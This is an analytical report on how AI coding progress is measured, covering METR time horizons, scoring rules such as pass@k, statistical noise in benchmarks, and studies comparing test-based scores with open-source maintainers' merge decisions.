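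Excluding public tasks had a similar effect. Descriptions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are publicly available, so models may have seen them in training. Leaving these tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, in which models improve machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed successfully.

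Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation problems. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices.

### How errors in human times affect the result

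The task timings are uncertain, and METR's intervals do not account for this. METR used tasks with several successful attempts to estimate that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For times estimated by researchers or experts, the factor is about four.

Errors this large in task times probably make the horizons of the strongest models too high, because the longest times in any noisy list are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. Suppose a set contains many eight-hour tasks, and a few of them are listed at 20 hours by mistake. A model that can do eight-hour tasks will solve those as well and seem able to do 20-hour tasks.

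METR tested the size of this effect in two ways. First, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Second, it added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

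Another correction, in the opposite direction, accounts for failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful ones, although people who failed a task might have needed much longer to finish it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that this correction raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

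The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If every human time were twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon would also double, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without becoming steeper. An error changes the slope only if it affects long tasks more than short ones.

ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of that kind, which cannot be tested with the published data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Recent horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

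### The November 2026 update

METR published its next major revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and they say in the rest of the title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the revised set includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than before. It also has more open-ended work, including tasks that call for judgement, on which models still did worse than people.

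The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is more than three times METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February and equals the top of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year. Some of the difference from METR's estimate may come from the new tasks, as it did in January, so the two figures are not a reliable measure of nine months' progress.

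A doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to growth of about ten times a year, but it does not by itself show that progress has sped up. It is about 110 days, which is between the figures METR published in January of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on the original chart, but METR's first estimate in 2025 was seven months for the whole period from 2019. Progress at the new rate appears slightly faster than the four-month figure and about twice as fast as the seven-month one.

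### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon of 40 hours refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long a model works on its own. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents take fewer steps, look up less and often write a working program at the first attempt.

A model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours may succeed consistently on some 40-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. When METR examined GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. When a model attempted a task more than once, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time. They would expect about 60% if the result depended only on task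 length and luck. Trying again after a model fails on a task near its horizon is therefore less likely to work than the 50% figure suggests.

For work that has to be right, the 80% horizon is more relevant, and it is much shorter. For Opus 4.6 it was about 70 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

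The human times also come from people who are new to the project. A programmer who knows the code may need far less time for the same work, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Task length is measured for a single connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems would still count as one-hour tasks, because many people or copies of a model could do them at the same time. A typical task of many hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

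Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, while much paid work has neither. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed widely. It expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes the chart misleading about real research. At an 80% success rate, according to Naam, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as those Google reports. The benchmark horizons are extrapolated from Epoch AI's index of model capability, so the ratios do not show how much METR's own measurements differ from work inside the companies.

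### Is human time a good measure of difficulty for an AI?

A task can take a person a long time for reasons that hardly affect an AI. Reading a long manual or writing several hundred lines of routine code takes a programmer much longer than it takes a model. A model can also fail at a short task, such as finding a mistake in an unfamiliar system, because it lacks the one good idea the task may require. METR calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. If human time were unrelated to that difficulty, a longer horizon would be little evidence that a model had improved.

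On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans is closely related to its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the models' successes and failures, then compared these estimates with the human times. They let the relationship take any form in which longer tasks were at least as hard as shorter ones. Over the whole range, longer tasks were clearly harder for the models. Their statistical models also predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than METR's approach, which assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

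The main exception is between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with task length. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This most affects models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for them fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

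The overall trend holds despite this. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's horizons. So METR's line seems to be a good record of which models are more capable on this task set, and by roughly how much, even where the labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

The time a task takes humans predicts a model's success less reliably outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the two had little connection on questions about videos, and a later study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon is hard to interpret in such fields because a model may fail many short tasks and complete many long ones.

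*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. An increase in the horizon from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller advance than an increase from ten hours to twenty. If so, the words "exponential" and "slowing" describe the chosen scale as much as the models. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found supports this objection. But unlike an abstract ability score, the horizon is directly useful to someone deciding whether to give an agent a day-long software task, even if each doubling doesn't represent the same advance.

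Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that the relationship between task length and difficulty might change for tasks longer than 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again, for example if 80-hour tasks were mostly longer versions of the same work, and horizons would then rise quickly with little real improvement. Difficulty could also rise more steeply, and horizons would then seem to stall while models went on improving. The tasks that METR added in November include some longer than 30 hours. To detect such changes, Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing a chart of each new model's success rate at several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the lines for two lengths run close together, a rise in the horizon from one length to the other represents little progress.

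## How do the scoring rule and random variation change the size of a gain?

Evaluators turn a model's passes and failures into a score, and the rule they choose can make the same improvement look like one point or 25. The score also varies by chance, because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Either effect can be larger than the few points that often separate successive models.

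### One success, or success every time

Imagine two successive models. The older one has a 60% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, and the newer one has an 80% chance. Alongside pass@k, which needs only one success in k attempts, researchers use pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

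| Scoring rule | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| At least one of five (pass@5) | 99.0% | 99.97% | 1 point |
| All five (pass^5) | 7.8% | 32.8% | 25 points |

In practice, evaluators don't know p. They let the model attempt each task n times, count the passes, c, and average these estimates over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

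pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a model passes three of ten attempts at a task, the ten attempts form C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs. Neither attempt passes in 21 of these pairs, so at least one passes in the other 24. Both pass in three. Pass@2 is therefore 24/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%.

The pass@k formula, which Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex, assumes that the n attempts are complete and independent. Jiang and colleagues warn against counting unit tests as attempts. A single submission that passes four of ten tests would then get a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five would get 100%, although neither solved its task.

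Pass@k suits users who can check many answers automatically, and pass@1 suits those who need a single attempt to work. Pass^k suits an agent that has to do the same kind of job every night unsupervised. Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and gives the example of a twenty-sided die, which lands on a given number in only 5% of rolls but has a 99.4% chance of landing on it at least once in 100 rolls (its pass@100).

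Real benchmarks show smaller differences between the rules than the imaginary pair does, because their tasks vary in difficulty. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified. If all tasks were equally hard, its pass@5 would be 99% and its pass^5 10%, but the measured values were 76.2% and 49.1%. As on METR's tasks, a model often passes nearly every attempt at a given task or almost none, and on such tasks the choice of rule makes little difference.

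*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for successive models under two scoring rules. The benchmark has 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests or reorganise code.

| Change of model | One attempt | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 34.9% to 41.9% | 22.9% to 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 | 37.4% to 43.5% | 24.3% to 29.2% |

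The gains are six or seven points on one attempt and five or six on all three, so the scoring rule hardly affects the measured progress here.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks first. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but solved only 17.6% on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share solved on all 20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second when all 20 had to succeed.

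The same average can also come from different patterns of success. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and the rest never, so it scores 60% under every rule. Another solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, so its pass@4 is 90% and its pass^4 is zero. A new generation of models might improve by solving new tasks or by failing less often on tasks that earlier models sometimes solved. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the gains from replacing a single pass with an agentic loop came from failing less often on such tasks. Pass@k with a large k would largely miss these gains.

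Some evidence suggests that reliability has improved more slowly than average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small improvements in reliability. However, it used general agent tasks, and its measures deliberately exclude how often a model succeeds. For a task with success rate p, its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², so a model that always fails gets a perfect 1. If that model improves until it solves the task half the time, its score falls to 0. Pass^k could therefore have risen even though these reliability scores improved only slightly.

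### Points, failures and odds

Researchers can report a gain as percentage points, as the share of failures the new model eliminates, or as a change in log-odds. For a score s, the log-odds are ln(s / (1 − s)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The table compares three gains of five percentage points.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Share of failures removed | Gain in log-odds |
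|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

A rise from 90% to 95% is the same five points as a rise from 50% to 55%, but it halves the number of failures and is nearly four times as large in log-odds. Log-odds are symmetric around 50%, so doubling a score from 5% to 10% is as large a gain as going from 90% to 95%.

Each scale suits a different purpose. Percentage points show how many more tasks per hundred the new model completes. The share of failures removed is more useful to a team that has to find and repair every failure, because the number of failures determines the team's workload. Log-odds are better for comparing gains that start from different scores, because equal improvements in capability add equal amounts of log-odds when scores follow the usual S-shaped curve. Even a few impossible tasks would break this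 pattern near 100%.

For the imaginary pair of models, the order of the scoring rules by size of gain depends on the scale. Pass@5 has the smallest gain in points but the largest in log-odds, at 3.5, compared with 1.8 for pass^5 and 1.0 for pass@1. The newer model fails 97% fewer tasks than the older one under pass@5, 50% fewer under pass@1 and 27% fewer under pass^5. However, a benchmark of 500 tasks could barely measure the pass@5 gain, because the older model would fail about five tasks and the newer one probably none.

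### Partial credit

Under the usual all-or-nothing rule, small improvements compound across a task's requirements, just as they do across its steps. If a task has 20 independent requirements, increasing the success rate on each from 90% to 95% raises the score by 5 points with partial credit and by 24 points under the all-or-nothing rule.

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score. Its 20 tasks take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average and include building, extending, repairing and reorganising software. The step score is the average percentage of a task's required steps that the agent completed. A task passes only if the agent completes every step and breaks nothing that worked before. Each model attempted every task three times.

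| Change of model | Tasks passed | Passed at least once in three | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 16.7% to 16.7% | 20% to 25% | 47.1% to 50.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max to GPT-5.2 Codex | 11.7% to 10.0% | 15% to 15% | 41.8% to 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.3 Codex | 10.0% to 15.0% | 15% to 20% | 39.1% to 44.1% |

Opus 4.6 shows no progress over its predecessor on the first measure and a little on the other two. All of these changes could be luck, because there are only 20 tasks and the difference between 20% and 25% is a single task.

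Partial credit can show progress on tasks that no model finishes, but an average step score can hide wide variation between runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 50.7%, but it completed less than 30% of the steps in 38% of its runs and all of them in 20%. The size of a step is also somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers divided some tasks into steps themselves. The approach is still spreading, and according to *RealCLI* (2026), Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench also scores subtasks.

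Credit for leaving existing functions intact is even less informative. Every model scored above 98% on those steps, including models that broke something in almost a third of their runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the lowest score for completing required steps, was also the least likely to break anything. Feng and colleagues think this was because it changed less code.

Benchmark designers also choose whether to let an agent see what failed and try again. Without feedback, Opus 4.6 passed 16.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.3 Codex passed 15.0%. When the agents could revise their work after seeing the test results, the rates rose to 55% and 40%. Opus 4.6's lead grew from 1.7 percentage points to 15, which is equivalent to three tasks.

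### What a total can hide

A total score can stay almost the same while its components change a lot. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents built one application 90 times from the same detailed specification. The application was an online board where teams post and discuss comments about their work. An evaluator checked 14 criteria, giving three points if a feature worked at once, two if the agent fixed it after one message describing the fault, and one if it never worked. The maximum total was 42.

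The average total rose from 40.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 41.3 for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 average includes runs at a higher reasoning effort that Opus 4.6 did not offer. At equal effort, the average totals differed by only about 0.2 points, but the scores on two criteria differed sharply.

| Worked on the first try | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged application, using the tool Docker | 5 of 26 runs | 18 of 24 runs |
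| Application on the developer's own machine | 25 of 26 runs | 14 of 24 runs |

The newer model was much better at packaging the application but much worse at getting it to start on an ordinary computer, and these changes largely cancelled out. The scoring also made them look small, because a run lost only one point out of 42 for a fault that the agent repaired after one message. A run in which every feature failed at first and then worked would still score 28.

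Raising the reasoning effort also produced a gain that barely showed in the average score. Opus 4.7's average in the main set of runs rose from 41.0 to 41.8, while the share of runs that needed no correction rose from 28% to 89%, a large improvement for a user who wants working software without further messages.

The study covers only one application, and one person graded how well it worked. Mehta also chose the comparisons after collecting the data, which makes striking differences easier to find. Some failures may have occurred because the evaluator tested the result on a Windows computer that differed from the agent's environment. The results are therefore stronger evidence that totals can hide changes than that Opus 4.7 is generally worse at setting up software.

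### The argument over sudden jumps

An earlier dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly centred on all-or-nothing scoring. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Scores for such abilities often stayed near zero and then rose steeply as models grew.

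In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the steep rise in scores often came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has L digits and a model gets each one right with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is right is about pᴸ, and the expected number of wrong digits is L(1 − p). On a five-digit answer, as p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

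Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when GPT-3 models did arithmetic. The jump appeared when they required an exact answer and disappeared when they counted wrong digits in the same outputs. Small tests had also made weak models look incapable, but with more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

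Several replies argued that some jumps still appear under a different measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text. On two sets of exam questions, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability the models assigned to the right answer, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point. The Brier score, another continuous measure, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, started improving earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score need not mean better performance on the task.

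*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same kind of model to do addition from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used, under which scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as a jump.

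The replies show that sudden improvements can happen, but a steep rise in an all-or-nothing coding score is still weak evidence of a sudden change in the model unless partial scores also rise steeply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking other prompts and subsets of the tasks as well. The jump can matter to users even if the model improved gradually, because software that meets 19 of its 20 requirements may be useless to them.

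### How much of a gain could be luck?

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its designers could have chosen. As Anthropic (2024) points out, a model can therefore beat another simply because the selection happened to suit it. For a score s on n tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this error, is:

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The standard error for a score of 80% on 500 tasks is 1.8 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 3.5 points either way. If two models each scored near 80% on different sets of 500 tasks, the margin for the difference between their scores would be about five points.

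Successive models usually take the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. Tasks that both models pass or both fail show no difference between them. Only b, the number that the newer model alone passes, and c, the number that the older model alone passes, affect the gain:

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the older model passes 400 of 500 tasks and the newer one passes 415, a gain of three points. If 30 tasks are passed only by the newer model and 15 only by the older one, the margin of error is 2.6 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gain. Without the task-by-task results, the margin of error would be 4.8 points, and the same gain would be inconclusive. The models' results differ on only 45 tasks, so replacing a few of those tasks could change which model is ahead.

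Published margins of error can also be too narrow. Raghavendra and colleagues give Opus 4.7 a margin of 3.3 points on SWE Atlas by treating three attempts at each of 284 tasks as 852 independent results. But attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Allowing for this widens the margin to about five points, which puts the seven-point gain over Opus 4.6 close to the limit of what chance could produce, unless comparing the models task by task narrows the margin.

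Averaging repeated runs on the same tasks reduces only the error from luck in individual attempts. Devstral-2's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, and the total standard error for a single run was 2.2 points. Luck therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variance, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest. Even unlimited runs would reduce the margin of error only from 4.2 points to 3.6.

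Repetition helps more when the question is whether one model beats another on these particular tasks. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the gain to detect, each model needs about this many runs:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / d)²

These constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point gain takes nine runs of each model, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. Many companies and researchers report a single run.

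Benchmark totals vary much less than results on individual tasks. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 six times on SWE-bench Lite, each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks. Together, the runs solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so different runs solved different tasks. Someone who compares two models on a few of their own tasks sees this larger variation.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured random variation between runs on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. With 52 runs of each combination of agent and model, a larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average than a smaller one from the same family, a gain far too consistent to be due to chance. The smaller model still won 28% of comparisons between single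 runs. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model. On flights from a later year, however, the programs kept only a third of their improvement.

Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, found even noisier results. In one test, agents tried to make code run faster, and a score of 1 meant no change. Repeated runs of GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting had a standard deviation of 0.075. The best and worst of the GPT models and settings that Luu tried averaged 1.055 and 0.986. That gap of 0.069 is smaller than the standard deviation, so a single run of each could easily put the worst ahead of the best.

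Luu also tested "caveman mode", an instruction that makes a model write tersely. After one run each, caveman mode led the normal mode by 1.027 to 0.987. After two runs each, their averages were equal, and after 50, caveman mode led by 1.03 to 1.01. On two other tasks, it probably made the results worse. Whether GPT-5.5 beat the older GPT-5.4 also depended on the task. It did worse at this optimisation task but much better at writing a program to play a board game.

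Luu spent about 15 seconds describing each test to an agent, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is better. Large variation between runs can also hide a real difference between settings. An average of 50 runs with a standard deviation of 0.075 has a standard error of about 0.011, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.069, but comparing a single run of each setting would not reliably show that gap.

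## What happens to the trend when maintainers judge the code?

Tests decided most of the scores discussed so far, but in a real project someone usually reads a change before merging it. Maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests. In the most detailed comparison, from March 2026, AI models scored about 24 points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when tests did. It is much less certain that models also improve more slowly by the maintainers' standard.

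### Faults that tests don't catch

Tests miss any fault that doesn't change the results they check. Code that passes may be hard to read, or may duplicate something the project already has. It may also have a side effect in a part of the program that no test covers, or fail on an input nobody thought to try.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from jsonschema, a C++ program that printed warnings from many places. The task was to send them all through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the new place.

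METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an early indication of how often code that passes its tests is still not ready to merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed all the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. Of those four, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong in a way the tests had missed.

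A change can still save work even if maintainers reject it. METR estimated that each of the four rejected changes would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the 1.3 hours a maintainer needed for the average task. These are rough guesses from a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* summarises METR's larger study, in which four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush recruited the maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would with any pull request, and did not know whether a person or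 a model had written the code. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

The main analysis covers the 265 changes that passed the tests and counts every change that failed them as rejected. This assumption seems fair, because the maintainers also looked at a few failed changes and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of 27 issues.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so Whitfill and colleagues tested how the maintainers would treat good human work by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human changes, including most of those they rejected, as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

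The researchers then divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model attempts 100 issues, passes the tests on 60 and has 34 changes accepted. Its automatic score is 60%, and its adjusted maintainer score is 34/68, or 50%. The adjustment reduces the gap between the automatic and maintainer scores from 26 points to 10. A model whose changes did as well as the merged human ones would score 100% on both measures.

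After adjustment, the five models scored an average of 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. The published figures imply average scores of about 58% from the tests and 33% from the maintainers. The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline, which is based on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would make the gap 16 to 30 points.

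### The gap in scores and the gap in progress

The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly, by 9.6 points a year, but the table shows this result is much less stable. Standard errors are in brackets, and a positive number in the last column means the automatic scores rose faster.

| Comparison | Gap in score | Gap in yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
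| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.6) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The maintainers' scores are well below the test scores in every row. Which scores rose faster varies, and in scikit-learn it was the maintainers'. For all five models, the 95% interval for the difference in yearly gains runs from about −1 to 20 points. For the four that led at release, it runs from about −20 to 28, so the maintainers' scores could be rising much more slowly than the test scores, much faster or at the same rate.

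Part of the 9.6-point difference also exists because the maintainer scores started lower. The published results imply that the automatic scores rose about 28 points a year and the adjusted maintainer scores about 18. If the maintainers had accepted the same share of test-passing changes from every model, their scores would have risen about 16 points a year. The actual rise was slightly faster, so the slower trend in points is not evidence that newer models were writing code to satisfy tests at the expense of quality.

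The study also converted both sets of scores into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks. The interval for the difference in doubling times was so wide that the researchers advised against taking the difference seriously.

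According to The Decoder, Becker wrote on X that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would close quickly. At that rate, the horizon based on maintainer review would rise from 8 minutes to 50 in about eight to sixteen months. But this assumes that the horizon doubles as quickly under review as under tests, which the study could not establish.

The review differed from a real one in several ways. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer's comments. Whitfill and colleagues therefore do not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and they think better prompts could fix many of the rejected changes. The maintainers had to work without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on each proposed change. The researchers also removed stray debugging files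 and told the maintainers not to penalise missing tests, and both choices favoured the models. The newest model tested, Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

### Gains that one measure sees and the other misses

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes show progress that a single pass rate does not show. They chose from three main reasons: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality.

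From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. On many issues, the newer model's code passed the tests where the older model's had failed, but it was untidy. That is progress, because working code that needs tidying is closer to finished than code that doesn't work, but a measure that counts only merges doesn't capture it.

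The next step, from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, shows the opposite. The number of changes that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63, while most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure. Across the two steps, the automatic scores show a large gain followed by a small one, and merge rates show the reverse.

Better test scores did not always mean fewer serious faults among the changes that passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more cases where its passing changes did not solve the problem. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, about as many as Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. GPT-5's estimated time horizon was 39 minutes based on the tests and two minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

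### Did merge rates improve at all?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the merge rates and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post compared three descriptions of the data: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. For each, it left out one model at a time, fitted the description to the other models' results and predicted the missing one. The constant had the smallest squared error, at 0.0100, against 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

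Those errors correspond to typical misses of about 10 points for the constant and 11 for the line. With only five models, a one-point difference is too small to tell which description is right. A constant can easily have the smaller error even when the true trend is upward, because a line fitted to four models can change a lot if one of them is unusual. If the constant were right, merge rates would not have risen since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest and weakest model in the study.

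The choice of models adds to the problem. Three of the five are from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line, one is from its larger Opus line and one is from OpenAI, so they do not form a series of one company's best models. The OpenAI model comes near the end of the period, and its weak code quality flattens the trend line. The post is right that METR's data do not prove merge rates rose during 2025, but they do not prove that rates stood still either. According to the post, nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

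### How FrontierCode imitates a review

Asking maintainers to review every new model's code would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, maintainers write down their standards once so that software can apply them to any model's code. Lu and colleagues worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The first version, from June 2026, has 150 tasks. The hardest 100 form a set called Main, and the hardest 50 form Diamond.

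The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro and leave the model to infer much of what the maintainer wants. Each task has a rubric of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and the rest cover things like style and readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, if the criteria add up to ten points and a change misses only a style criterion worth two, it scores 80%.

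The grading software checks different criteria in different ways:

- Ordinary hidden tests check whether the change works. Where a valid solution may use different names or wording, a language model first adapts the tests to fit it.
- The agent's own tests run on the old, faulty code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there would not have detected the problem.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch edits that go beyond the task.
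- A language model reads the change and judges its quality against a written instruction.

In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, the clumsy handling of long warnings is a blocker, so a change with the right output still scores zero.

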